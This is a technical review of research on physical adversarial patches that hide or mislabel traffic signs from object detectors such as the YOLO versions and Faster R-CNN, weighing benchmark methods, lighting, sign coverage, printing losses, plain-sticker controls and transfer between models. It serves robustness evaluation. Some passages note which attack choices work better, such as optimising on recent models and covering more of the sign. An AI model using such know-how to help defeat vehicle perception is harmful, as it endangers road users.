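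For small patches, the synthetic test overstates the attack success rate (ASR) by 29 points for DINO, 34 for Faster R-CNN and 50 for YOLOF. It also poorly predicts which signs are vulnerable. On YOLOF, the small patch succeeded on at least 99.9% of both synthetic squares and synthetic large rectangles, but on photographs the rates were 65.6% and 11.7%. Changing the range of rotations used to make the patch, an apparently minor setting, moved the synthetic ASR by 20 to 40 points for many signs.

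With Faster R-CNN, the patch succeeded on 98.8% of synthetic circles but only 26.2% of photographed ones. The synthetic circles are an unrealistically easy target because they all use one drawing, while real circles include many different signs. This can't fully explain the drop, because the rate for octagons also fell, from 97.5% to 27.7%, even though nearly all octagons are stop signs and look much alike.

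This gap is a good reason to doubt success rates measured with pasted drawings. It is a weaker reason to doubt the main RP2, SIB and FTE results, because the original teams measured those by filming printed signs in real light.

### The effect of lighting

Much of the gap between photographed and synthetic signs seems to come from lighting. When Hingun and colleagues left out the brightness adjustment, mAP under attack fell from 47.4% to 30.6% for YOLOF and from 53.2% to 39.3% for Faster R-CNN. They report that ASR rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN, which is over 40% of the gap for both detectors.

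Geometry had a much smaller effect. Replacing the perspective transform with translation and scaling lowered mAP by 1.4 points for YOLOF and 3.3 for Faster R-CNN.

The formula for relighting suggests why. An optimised patch can use the full range from black to saturated colour, and the detector responds to the contrasts between neighbouring areas. Relighting multiplies each contrast by $\alpha$, which removes 70% of it in the example of the shaded sign. But most signs that a driver needs to read face the road, and turning a sign by 30 degrees makes it only 13% narrower. The attacker also prepares for such turns by rotating the patch during optimisation, whereas the attacks' default settings included no random changes in colour or brightness.

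*AdvScene*'s main finding is that distance and viewing angle largely determine whether a patch works, which is compatible with the result from Hingun and colleagues. They drew the patch in several ways on the same photograph, so the camera and the sign never moved. *AdvScene* moved a virtual camera around the sign and did not vary the lighting. Perspective can have a small effect on how a patch should be drawn in one photograph even if moving the camera has a large effect on the attack.

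REAP's lighting model is also simple enough to affect the results. It applies the same two numbers to the whole sign and to all three colours, so it can't reproduce a shadow across half the sign or the glare from glossy paper. No part of the patch can be brighter than the 80th percentile of the sign's own pixel values, even though real white paper may be brighter.

The results also depend on the choice of percentiles. YOLOF's mAP under attack was 41.7% with the 5th and 95th percentiles, 47.4% with the 20th and 80th, and 50.4% with the 30th and 70th. Hingun and colleagues sensibly chose the 20th and 80th because they best matched the 44 pairs of photographs. Still, a modest error in the simulated contrast would change the measured strength of every patch in the benchmark.

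### Whether the attacks were strong enough

To check whether their attacks were too weak, the team added random colour changes and noise while optimising the patch, which should make it work under more varied conditions. Faster R-CNN's false negative rate on the full benchmark stayed between 15.4% and 16.1%.

That check may have tested the wrong kind of variation. In experiments with image classifiers, *AdvScene* found that patches made with only blur, noise and compression had almost no effect outside the view they were optimised for. Simulated changes in perspective, rotation and scale provided nearly all the benefit. REAP's attacks already included rotations of up to 15 degrees and the real angles of the training photographs, but five photographs cover very few angles. Hingun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might benefit from more images, but they used only five to leave enough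 signs for testing.

Their appendix contains stronger attacks than DPatch with PGD, the one used in the main tables. On YOLOF, RP2 with the Adam optimiser reached an ASR of 48.0% with a small patch, nine points more than DPatch with PGD. The best combination beat DPatch with PGD by only two points on Faster R-CNN and about four points on DINO. The team chose DPatch with PGD because it performed consistently well against the detectors they had trained to resist patches. That is a reasonable way to choose one attack for all the models, but it makes the ordinary detectors look somewhat more robust in the main tables than they were against the strongest attacks.

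The earlier version of the paper attacked Faster R-CNN with ShapeShifter, an algorithm designed for that detector, and small patches had an average ASR of 24.7% over the same 11 classes. In the published version, that average is 39.2%. For octagons, the ASR rose from 2.5% to 27.7% with the same patch size and the same type of detector.

The team changed several things between the versions, including the attack and the confidence thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference in results. They also moved from the 10th to the 20th percentile for relighting, but that should have made the patches weaker. The first result was a very poor measure of how well Faster R-CNN resists stop-sign patches.

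The earlier version also tests an attacker who makes a separate patch for every sign and knows exactly how it will appear in the photograph. This raised the average ASR on Faster R-CNN from 24.7% to 35.2%. Hingun and colleagues describe such a test as an upper bound on what any attacker could achieve, since no real attacker would have this information, but the later single patch per class exceeded it, reaching 39.2%. Optimising thousands of patches is so slow that the team cut the process from 1,000 steps to 200, and the experiment still took about ten days. They note that the result could mean either that detectors are more robust than expected or that existing attacks are far from the best possible.

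Adversarial training, which adds patched signs to the training images, cut the attack success rate of small patches on REAP-S to between 0.1% and 12.7%. Using a separate patch for each sign, however, raised the rate to between 2.7% and 28.2%.

The tests may also be weak in how they position the patch. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) criticizes most patch evaluations for fixing the position in advance and concentrating on the pattern. REAP's standard tests also use preset positions. Hingun and colleagues list placement among the most important factors, but their tables don't compare different positions on the sign. A real attacker could try several positions and keep the most effective one.

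### One photograph of each sign

REAP tests each sign in a single photograph, so it can't measure how consistently a patch hides a sign from an approaching car, whose camera captures the sign many times from different distances and angles. An ASR of 39% could mean that a patch hides every sign for 39% of the approach, which would usually give the car plenty of chances to detect each one. It could also mean that the patch never hides most signs but hides the other 39% for the whole approach, so the car would not detect those at all.

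*AdvScene* tries to fill this gap by building a 3D model of a real scene from many photographs, fixing a patch to an object in it and moving a virtual camera. In 28 driving scenes from the Waymo dataset, patches that hid a traffic sign from YOLOv8 or RT-DETR in one view became less effective as the view changed. Their effectiveness fell unevenly because a car passes a roadside sign on one side, so the viewing angle becomes increasingly steep. A patch that works in one photograph may therefore fail for much of the drive.

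The paper also criticises evaluations that draw flat patches onto images. The researchers printed patches for seven objects, including three traffic signs, and photographed each object about 305 times. They compared the printed patches' success rate with that of a flat digital patch drawn for the same camera position. At distances under 1 m and angles over 45 degrees, the drawn patch succeeded in 59.9% of views and the printed one in 0.2%.

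REAP is less prone to this error than the comparison suggests. *AdvScene* attributes the failure to drawn patches that still look front-facing when the camera moves to the side. REAP sets each patch's slant from the sign's outline in the photograph, so the patch should narrow along with the sign. Also, few road photographs are taken within a metre of a sign.

At distances of 3 m or more, the drawn patches in *AdvScene* instead succeeded less often than the printed ones. The rates were 13.9% and 24.7% in nearly head-on views, and 8.3% and 20.2% at angles between 15 and 45 degrees. If REAP had the same bias, it would understate the threat. The three-dimensional reconstruction was no more accurate for the head-on views, with a predicted success rate of 42.2%. These results come from an image classifier and attacks that aimed for one particular wrong label, so they can't be used to correct REAP's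 figures. But they show that a digital test can overstate or understate an attack's success, and that matching the patch's appearance isn't enough to validate the test.

### How much of the sign the patch covers

Patch size relative to the sign probably affects REAP's headline result more than any of these details. For several signs, the table gives the published ASR and the share of the sign that a 10-by-10-inch patch would cover, calculated from the dimensions Hingun and colleagues assigned to each class.

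| Sign class | Share covered | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rectangle | 6% | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Octagon | 9% | 27.7% | 18.6% |
| Upside-down triangle | 10% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Circle | 15% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Square | 18% | 80.1% | 65.6% |
| Triangle | 18% | 65.7% | 58.7% |
| Small rectangle | 23% | 62.0% | 80.1% |

The patch succeeds on fewer than 30% of signs in classes where it covers 15% of the sign or less, and on well over half in classes where it covers 18% or more. Coverage isn't the only difference between these classes, and some of the successes may be confusions between signs of similar shape. Even so, the average attack success rate of 39% combines signs on which the patch rarely works with others on which it usually does.

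Hingun and colleagues attribute the high success rates of the early stop-sign attacks by Eykholt and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues (SIB) to patch size, writing that both used patches close to the largest in REAP. For SIB, that comparison is only approximate. On REAP's standard 36-inch stop sign, the medium patch covers about 19% of the face and the two large patches together cover 37%. SIB's stickers covered 20–25%, so they were closer in area to the medium patch.

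The early results look much less exaggerated with either comparison. The medium patch has an ASR of 38% to 56% on REAP-S, and the large ones reach 82% to 86%. The original outdoor rates of 63.5% for RP2 and 60.5% for SIB fall between those ranges. In the earlier version of the paper, the medium patch succeeded on 37.9% of stop signs with YOLO v5, and the large ones on 90.3% with Faster R-CNN. FTE altered the entire face of a sign and succeeded 98.8% of the time. When Hingun and colleagues covered whole signs with a patch, all three ordinary detectors failed on more than 99% of them.

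The agreement may be partly a coincidence. The early teams attacked different detectors, counted clean misses as successes and filmed from no more than 30 m. In a 2,048-pixel-wide image from a typical wide-angle camera, a 10-inch patch is about 45 pixels across at 9 m and only 14 at 30 m. REAP's photographs include signs at many distances, but its tables don't break down results by distance. The large patches' estimated ASR is also lower on the full benchmark, at 48% to 67%, than on REAP-S. REAP suggests that small patches are fairly weak, but it gives little reason to think that the early figures were far too high for the patch sizes involved.

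A small physical test also suggests that covering a moderate part of a sign can be enough to fool a classifier at close range. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used RP2 to make two printed bars that covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Four ordinary classifiers were tested on photographs of the sign from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 m, and they got 10 of the 16 answers wrong. The sample is very small, and a classifier is easier to fool than a detector.

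REAP may also underestimate how much of a sign a given patch would cover. The benchmark assigns every sign the official American size for expressways, because the true dimensions can't be determined from the photographs. Stop signs range from 24 to 48 inches across. A 10-by-10-inch patch would cover 21% of the smallest and 5% of the largest, but in REAP it always covers 9%. Many of the photographs show ordinary streets, where signs tend to be smaller than on expressways, so a real 10-inch patch would often cover more of the sign than it does in REAP.

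The largest patches, two 10-by-20-inch rectangles, cover 58% of a circular sign and nearly all of a small rectangular one. Blank paper of that size would hide most of the information on the sign, so some of these patches' 82% to 86% success rate must come from covering it. The REAP tables include no unoptimised patch for comparison, so they can't show how much the optimised pattern adds.

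## Does an optimised patch do more than a plain square once it is printed?

Any sticker hides part of a sign, so a detector may miss the sign just as it might miss one behind a branch. Researchers can measure this effect with an occlusion control, which is a plain sticker of the same size in the same place. Only the difference between the two results comes from the optimised pattern. Suppose a detector finds all 100 signs in a test when they are bare, 80 when they carry a plain sticker, and 40 when they carry an optimised patch. The patch has a success rate of 60%, but a third of that comes from covering the sign.

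Replications need a plain square as a control because the effect of covering part of the sign and the effect of the optimised pattern can change separately. A newer detector might recognise partly covered signs better without resisting optimised patterns any better. Covering also requires no knowledge of the model, so it can lower the detection rate of a detector the attacker has never seen. A modest success rate in a transfer test could therefore come entirely from covering.

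Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, drew patches onto people in photographs, rather than onto signs, and measured average precision. On YOLO v2 it was 63.6% with no patch, 48.0% with a plain grey patch and 10.7% with an optimised one, so covering part of the person accounts for about 30% of the loss. On one version of Faster R-CNN the figures were 78.7%, 45.9% and 24.5%, so covering accounts for about 60%. Random noise reduced precision less than plain grey on all eight models, so using noise as the control would attribute more of the loss to the optimised pattern.

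### Printed patches against plain squares

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, made this comparison with printed patches on a stop sign. Naturalistic patches look like ordinary pictures. The attacker adjusts the numbers fed into an image generator, rather than the pixels directly, until the resulting picture lowers the detector's confidence. The team made three of these patches, starting from a peacock, a dog and a bear.

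The team optimised the patches on YOLOv5m and tested them on YOLOv5n, a smaller model that ran on a small test vehicle. Both models were trained on the same images, which the team made by pasting German traffic signs onto backgrounds from the vehicle's own camera. The test was therefore a transfer attack between two closely related models.

For each measurement, the vehicle and sign stood still for 15 seconds while the detector recorded its stop-sign confidence in every frame. The team tested three optimised patches, a plain white square and a plain black square, each in three sizes, at three places on the sign and at five distances. The table shows the average change in confidence compared with the bare sign, calculated from the team's published results.

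| Distance | Small: plain | Small: optimised | Medium: plain | Medium: optimised | Large: plain | Large: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | +0.01 | −0.18 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.38 m | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

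The small patches at 0.30 m give the clearest evidence that the optimised pattern has an effect. They lowered confidence by 0.13 to 0.22, while the small plain squares did almost nothing. Larger optimised patches lowered confidence further, but most of that drop came from covering the sign, since the large plain squares caused about 70% as large a drop at 0.30 m.

From 0.45 m onwards, the optimised patches had no advantage over plain squares on average. At 0.60 m, the large black square lowered confidence by 0.146, more than any optimised patch. The large white square lowered it by only 0.060, so if white paper had been the only control, two of the three patterns would have appeared to have an effect. At 0.90 m, nearly all the changes were very small, and the largest, −0.088, came from the large white square.

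Differences of a few hundredths may be noise. The bare sign's confidence varied irregularly with distance (0.71 at 0.38 m, 0.85 at 0.45 m and 0.79 at 0.60 m), and the team published no margins of error. But an error in the bare-sign measurement would shift every result at that distance equally, so it can't explain the gap between plain and optimised patches.

D'Urso and colleagues attribute the weaker effect at longer range to the patch occupying fewer pixels, but that can't be the whole explanation. The small patches fill 6.3% of the image at 0.30 m, and by geometry the large ones fill about the same share at 0.45 m. The optimised pattern had a clear effect with the small patches at 0.30 m but none with the large ones at 0.45 m.

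The study measured confidence rather than missed signs, and the choice of measure can change how much of the effect a plain square seems to explain. With large patches at 0.30 m, average confidence was 0.78 for the bare sign, 0.53 with a plain square and 0.43 with an optimised patch. If the detector reported only signs above a threshold of 0.5, it would miss the sign with the optimised patch but not with the plain square, so the whole effect would seem to come from the pattern. At a threshold of 0.6, it would miss the sign with either one, and the pattern would seem to add nothing. At the 0.25 that Jia and colleagues used for YOLO v5, neither would hide the sign. No patch in the study brought average confidence below 0.40, although it may have dropped further in individual frames or positions.

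The scale also limits what the results imply for roads. Even at 0.90 m, a large patch would fill about 1.6% of the image, whereas a 10-inch patch 9 m from a typical wide-angle road camera fills less than 0.1%. But if an attacker optimised the pixels directly on the target model, the pattern would probably add more to the attack than it did in these naturalistic patches. The study is good evidence that plain controls are necessary, but it can't show how much of RP2's or SIB's success came from covering the sign.

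### What a patch loses in printing

Printing and photographing an optimised patch can also weaken its effect. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and lighting, glare and the camera's processing change the colours again. A plain square has no fine pattern to lose, so these changes should narrow the gap between the optimised patch and the plain square.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) compared printed and digital patches in a fixed indoor scene containing everyday objects and a picture of a person, but no traffic signs. Rotating or resizing the patch affected printed and digital versions similarly, but changing the light affected them differently. This fits REAP's finding that lighting matters more than geometry.

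Their most quoted result is a discrepancy of up to 64% between physical and digital performance, even after they had aligned the two as closely as they could. It comes from one test with a coloured lamp, where YOLOv3 had an mAP of 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the digital test greatly overstated the patch's effect. To imitate the lamp digitally, the team had trained a small neural network on just 23 photographs to choose the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. The 64% is therefore a worst case under unusual light and a poor guide to the loss on an ordinary road sign.

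The brightness test is more relevant to driving. With the camera's exposure time fixed, the printed patch stopped working once bright parts of the image turned pure white, while the digital patch kept working at every brightness. A camera that adjusts its exposure would avoid some of this loss.

A second kind of patch in the study, made for YOLOv5, still worked when printed. When the team placed it directly over individual objects, the detector's average confidence fell from 0.78 to zero for the cup and from 0.67 to zero for the bottle, but only from 0.81 to 0.51 for the plant.

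When Schack and colleagues varied the size of this patch, they used a patch of random noise to control for occlusion. They accepted a result only if confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the optimised patch. They can't have applied this rule to the smallest patches, which barely lowered confidence, but it is a sensible safeguard for large ones. None of the patches in the stop-sign study by D'Urso and colleagues would have met this threshold, since the best lowered confidence by only 0.22 more than the stronger plain square did.

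In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss from printing. They attacked YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN with patches for a small car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, all 0.5 m from the camera. Average confidence was 0.97 with no patch, 0.66 with the digital patches and 0.90 with the same patches in print. The patches lost more than three quarters of their effect when printed, even though the team used an industrial printer that cost about $35,000.

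For the stop sign, YOLOv3's confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.82 with the digital patch, but only to 0.99 with the printed one. These patches were weak even before printing. The team used the default settings of a public toolkit and describes no adjustment for the printer's colours. The result shows that untuned patches can lose most of their effect when printed, but it probably overstates the loss for attacks designed for printing.

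They blame colour errors and camera noise, and report that 99% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. That figure is not very informative, because 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. A pixel counts as changed whether its brightness shifted slightly or its colour is completely wrong.

The team also tried optimising patches with a projector. A computer repeatedly projected a pattern onto the object, photographed the result and adjusted the pattern, so the optimisation took account of real light and the real camera. In one indoor test, this reduced YOLOv3's confidence in the stop sign to zero, compared with 1.00 for a printed patch. The detector was therefore not necessarily robust just because the printed patch had failed.

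It is less clear how much of the projector's success came from the pattern. A projector adds light to the object and its surroundings, and brighter projectors tended to work better. Biton and colleagues compared the projected patterns with bare objects and printed patches, but not with plain light of the same brightness, which would be the projector's equivalent of a blank sticker.

Other patches kept much more of their effect when printed. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) describes a pattern on transparent film that an attacker sticks to the camera lens. It hid 42.47% of stop signs in the digital test and 42.27% in the physical one, and a random pattern did much worse. But the conditions favoured the attack, because the camera filmed a computer screen and the patch stayed in the same place in the image.

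Zhao and colleagues compared digital and physical success rates for SIB. For the stop sign on a pole, the digital rates against YOLO v3 were 89% indoors and 73% outdoors, compared with the 92.4% and 53% already mentioned for real frames. Across all eight comparisons, which include Faster R-CNN and signs without a pole, the average loss from digital to physical was modest, at about 9 percentage points. The attack limited the patch to less saturated colours because printers reproduce them more accurately.

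### Controls in the early attacks

The headline rates for RP2, SIB and FTE come from filmed signs, so they already include any losses from printing. Such losses are a bigger problem for benchmarks that draw patches onto photographs, and for later teams whose printers reproduce a pattern less faithfully than the original team's did.

A more serious concern is that a patch may work simply by covering part of the sign, because none of the three papers reports a test with a plain sticker. The 2018 paper by Eykholt and colleagues that applied RP2 to detectors doesn't give a detection rate for the bare sign either. Zhao and colleagues and Jia and colleagues did test the bare sign, which controls for distance and poor visibility but can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the sign.

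FTE changes the whole face of the sign while trying to keep it close to the original, so a sign with equally strong random changes would be a better control than a blank sticker.

Still, several results suggest that the early attacks did not succeed mainly by covering part of the sign. The stop signs altered to fool classifiers in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* were an accidental control, and both detectors still found them. In the RP2 videos, YOLO v2 detected the stop sign again in many frames as the camera came very close and the stickers began to leave the picture. Part of the sign was also out of view by then, so the detector evidently didn't need to see all of it.

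SIB's red patches come closest to a proper control. Zhao and colleagues tested several styles of patch, all covering 20–25% of the sign. Outdoors, the red patches hid the sign from YOLO v3 in only 30% of frames, while every other style hid it in more than half, so area alone can't explain the higher rates. But red blends into a stop sign, so a white or black patch might have hidden it more often than the red ones did.

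Attacks that aim for a specific wrong answer are stronger evidence, because covering a sign should rarely produce the answer the attacker chose in advance. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of frames, and labelled the bare sign correctly in every frame. In a similar driving test, Jia and colleagues made YOLO v5 detect a 40 km/h sign as 60 km/h in 92.9% of frames. They also made a pattern from a blank image, with no real sign to cover, and the detector reported it as a 5 km/h sign in 60.5% of frames.

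The printed patterns clearly had an effect beyond covering part of the sign. For the hiding attacks, the size of that effect is unknown. Subtracting a standard amount for covering would not recover it, because the right amount depends on the detector, the threshold, the distance and even the colour of the plain patch used as a control. The best available guess for RP2 comes from a test by Wu and colleagues on the same detector, YOLO v2. The pattern caused about 70% of the loss in detection, but the test involved detecting people rather than signs, and the patches were not printed.

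Low transfer rates are harder to interpret. In the Irvine group's test on six other detectors, the old attacks hid a stop sign within 10 m in about 30% of frames. The test had no plain sticker for comparison, so this could be because the patterns still work on unfamiliar detectors, or because the detectors have trouble detecting a partly covered sign.

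## Are newer YOLO versions harder to fool?

Researchers have attacked most YOLO versions since YOLOv2, and their results don't show a steady gain in robustness. When the attacker has full access to the model, YOLOv5 seems about as easy to fool as YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. There is little evidence on signs from YOLOv8 onwards, but tests with people instead of signs suggest that a model's size can matter as much as its version. Several unrelated teams have released YOLO models, so a higher version number means a later model but not necessarily an improved version of the previous one.

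### Design changes since YOLOv2

YOLOv2 predicts boxes on a single grid. YOLOv3 introduced three grids, from coarse to fine, and later versions kept the idea. For a 640-by-640-pixel image, YOLOv5 uses grids of 20 by 20, 40 by 40 and 80 by 80 cells with three boxes per cell, which gives the 25,200 candidate boxes that FTE had to handle. A sign 64 pixels wide spans two cells on the coarsest grid and eight on the finest. Using several grids could make a sign harder to hide, because the attacker has to lower the scores of boxes on every grid. But the grids share most of the network that computes their features, so a pattern that corrupts those features can lower all the scores at once.

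The grids may also affect the sizes at which a patch works. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) designed a patch that takes effect only when the attacker uses sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser and blur the image. When they used it to make YOLOv5 report a stop sign that wasn't there, the success rate jumped at patch widths of 32 and 64 pixels. They attribute the jumps to YOLOv5's three scales.

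YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 also changed training by popularising mosaic augmentation, which joins four training images into one and often cuts objects off at the joins. A detector trained this way should cope better with partly covered signs, so a sticker should do less damage by hiding part of the sign. There is less reason to expect protection against an optimised pattern, because random cropping and recolouring almost never produce anything like one.

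Mosaic augmentation may even have created a weakness. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) tested 28 detectors in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* and found that all seemed sensitive to plain mid-grey patches. Training software often uses that shade to pad images and fill gaps in mosaics, so the detectors may have learned to treat it as empty space. This is the team's hypothesis, which they didn't test.

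Earlier YOLO versions such as YOLOv5 adjust template boxes, called anchors, and give each box an "objectness" score for whether it contains anything. YOLOv8 predicts boxes without anchors, uses separate branches for class and position, and has no objectness score. Objectness was a convenient target because lowering that one score hides a box whatever its class. An attacker on YOLOv8 can instead lower the stop-sign score directly, which is not obviously harder. Removing the anchors also cuts the number of candidate boxes from 25,200 to 8,400, so the attacker has fewer to suppress. Separate branches might keep the box accurate when a patch disrupts the class, but a sign with a low class score still goes undetected.

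YOLOv10 removed the step that deletes duplicate boxes. It trains one output head to allow duplicates and another to give a single box per object, and normally uses only the single-box head after training. A hiding attack might therefore have fewer confident boxes to suppress than in earlier versions, where a neighbouring box may stay above the threshold when a patch suppresses the best one. The attacker's advantage may be small, because both heads work from the same features.

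YOLO11 and YOLO12 also added attention layers, which could help or hurt robustness for the same reasons as in transformer detectors. The tests below compare whole models without testing each feature separately, so even if one version seems more robust than another, we can't tell which change was responsible.

### White-box tests on signs

Zhu and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 with patches optimised for each detector. They pasted objects carrying a patch into street photographs, with the patch covering about 20% of the object. Across eight object classes, the hiding attack succeeded on 94.0% of attempts against YOLOv3 and 91.9% against YOLOv5. An attempt counted as a success only if the detector found the object while the patch was inactive, so covering part of the object could not produce a success by itself. However, the blur that activates the patch may have caused some of the misses,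 and could have affected the two detectors differently.

RP2 also works well on YOLOv5. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a new defence against digital attacks on 256 stop signs from COCO. Without the defence, the small version of YOLOv5 failed on 70.1% of signs with an RP2 patch and 85.1% with an FTE patch. The original RP2 stickers hid a stop sign from YOLOv2 in 63.5% of outdoor frames.

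Those figures don't show that YOLOv5 is more vulnerable than YOLOv2. The new test was digital, counted badly placed boxes as failures and used a confidence threshold of 0.3. The original used 0.1, which makes it harder to hide a sign. The new test may also have included signs that YOLOv5 would have missed without a patch. But a copy of the detector trained on patched stop signs failed on only 15.3% of the signs with RP2 patches, so most of them were still recognisable. The ordinary model's high failure rate therefore can't come mainly from patches covering the signs or from signs being too small to detect.

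Wu, Guo and colleagues also printed a stronger patch, SysAdv, which the Irvine group had optimised using sign sizes from realistic driving. They drove towards the sign from 20 m away:

| Distance | Frames in which YOLOv5 failed |
|---|---|
| 20–12 m | Patch ineffective |
| 12–8 m | 78% |
| 8–4 m | 100% |
| 4–1 m | 46% |

The team suggests that the rate fell at the end because such close views were rare during optimisation. In the Irvine group's roadside videos, RP2 had hidden the sign from YOLOv2 in only 10.0% of frames at 5 to 10 m. YOLOv5 missed the sign more often at similar distances, but it faced a better attack and a different sign and camera.

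The best physical comparison between versions is still the Irvine group's FTE test, which used a patch made for each detector. After correction for signs missed even without a patch, YOLOv5 lost a slightly larger share of its detections than YOLOv3 did. All these results suggest that the changes between YOLOv2 and YOLOv5 did little to stop an attacker with full access.

In *Generating Naturalistic Adversarial Patch Using Generative AI for Robustness Evaluation*, Sya'ban, Rinaldi and Rahardjo report a much lower white-box attack success rate of 8.02% against YOLOv8x, the largest standard YOLOv8 model. Their small study at the Bandung Institute of Technology used Indonesian traffic signs and digital patches based on hand-drawn doodles.

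Their success rate is not the share of signs that the detector missed. It is the relative fall in mAP:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}-\text{mAP}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}}=\frac{0.885-0.814}{0.885}\approx 8.0\%$$

A patch can hide a sign in practice without lowering mAP much. For example, if a patch reduced a sign's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, a car with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would no longer report the sign, but mAP would barely change if few false boxes scored above 0.3. In the Bandung test, recall (the share of signs that the detector found) fell from 98.6% to 88.9%, a larger drop than in mAP.

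The attack was also weak by design. The team wanted patches that looked like ordinary vandalism, so they penalised the image generator for changing the original doodle too much. In their survey, people rated the most effective patches as the least natural. An attacker who didn't care about appearance could probably have had a much larger effect, so the 8.02% result is poor evidence that YOLOv8 resists patches.

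### Transfer tests on signs

Patches can transfer well between YOLO versions. Zhu and colleagues tested patches made for YOLOv3 on YOLOv5, and vice versa. Hiding attacks succeeded in 78.6% of attempts in one direction and 86.2% in the other. For appearing attacks, the rates were 87.1% and 93.8%. The researchers used a stop sign in their physical tests and some of their digital ones, but they don't name the object in the transfer test.

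The team attributes the high rates to the similar designs of the two YOLO models. Transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN was much weaker, averaging 49% over both kinds of attack. All three models were trained on COCO, so shared training images alone can't explain the difference.

An attack may not transfer even between detectors with similar designs, though. In 2024, researchers used their own road-sign dataset to make two attacks on YOLOv3, then tested them on other detectors. The table shows detection accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

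| Attack made on YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv7 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| TOG | 0.054 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| DPAttack | 0.082 | 0.836 | 0.893 | 0.685 |

TOG, which adds faint noise to the image, ruined YOLOv3's accuracy but had almost no effect on the other models. DPAttack, which concentrates its changes in small patches of pixels, transferred somewhat better to other models. It lowered accuracy by 0.103 on YOLOv7, 0.160 on YOLOv4, and 0.313 on Faster R-CNN, the oldest of the three.

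These results are a poor measure of YOLOv7's robustness. TOG had no effect on Faster R-CNN either, so it more likely failed because its noise was fitted very closely to YOLOv3 than because YOLOv7's design resists attacks in general. Zhu and colleagues varied the size, rotation and colour of their patches during optimisation, which probably helped the patches work on other models too.

The Bandung study extends the transfer evidence to YOLO11 and YOLO12. As a control, the team also tested the original doodles before optimising them. The last column below shows how much more of each detector's clean mAP the optimised patch removed than the original doodle did.

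| Detector | Clean mAP | Plain doodle | Optimised patch | Published success rate | Loss beyond the doodle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x (white-box) | 0.885 | 0.860 | 0.814 | 8.02% | 5.2% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.880 | 0.856 | 0.820 | 6.82% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.861 | 0.807 | 0.757 | 12.08% | 5.8% |
| YOLO11x | 0.877 | 0.856 | 0.839 | 4.33% | 1.9% |
| YOLO12x | 0.873 | 0.834 | 0.787 | 9.85% | 5.4% |

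YOLO12x looks more vulnerable than YOLOv8x in the published rates, even though the patches were made for YOLOv8x. Subtracting the effect of the doodle removes most of that difference. It also removes most of the gap between YOLOv8x and YOLOv8n, the smallest model, which performed poorly with any drawing on the sign.

YOLO12x looks worse when measured by recall. Its recall fell from 99.1% on clean signs to 93.8% with a doodle and 83.6% with an optimised patch, the largest total drop of the five models. YOLO11x had the smallest drop, from 97.2% to 91.1%.

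Sya'ban and colleagues suggest that YOLO11x's attention modules filter out the patch, while YOLO12x's attention mechanism wrongly treats it as an important signal. The experiment doesn't test either idea, and if attention can both protect and harm, it can explain almost any result. The test set had only 176 images, so some of the differences may be chance. The results still show that robustness didn't increase steadily from YOLOv8 to YOLO12.

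### Traffic lights and people

In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) compared YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 directly, using digital patches placed under traffic lights to make the detectors confuse red with green. With full access to models trained on four traffic-light datasets, they found YOLOv7 slightly more vulnerable. They credit YOLOv8's better augmentation and optimisation and its stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training images too closely. This explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no figures for the difference and doesn't test these features separately. The attack also changed the detector's label for the light, so the result may not apply to patches that hide a sign.

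Researchers have tested more of the recent versions on detecting people than on detecting traffic signs. Bayer, Münch and colleagues made ten patches for each of 28 detectors, including models from YOLOv7 to YOLOv10, and tested all 280 patches on every detector. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the most resistant to patches made on other kinds of detector. This is the best evidence that newer versions are harder to fool, but the small models of those versions were not as resistant.

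Patches made on the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models also transferred best to other detectors. A patch may transfer more easily from a new detector to an old one than the other way round. For example, Niederhut's shirt made for YOLOv3 often worked on YOLOv2, but not the reverse. In *AdvSerial*, a person patch made for YOLOv5 reached a success rate of 87.05% on YOLOv2. An attacker who wants to fool an unknown modern detector would do better to make the patch on a recent one, so replications that reuse patches from 2018 probably understate the threat.

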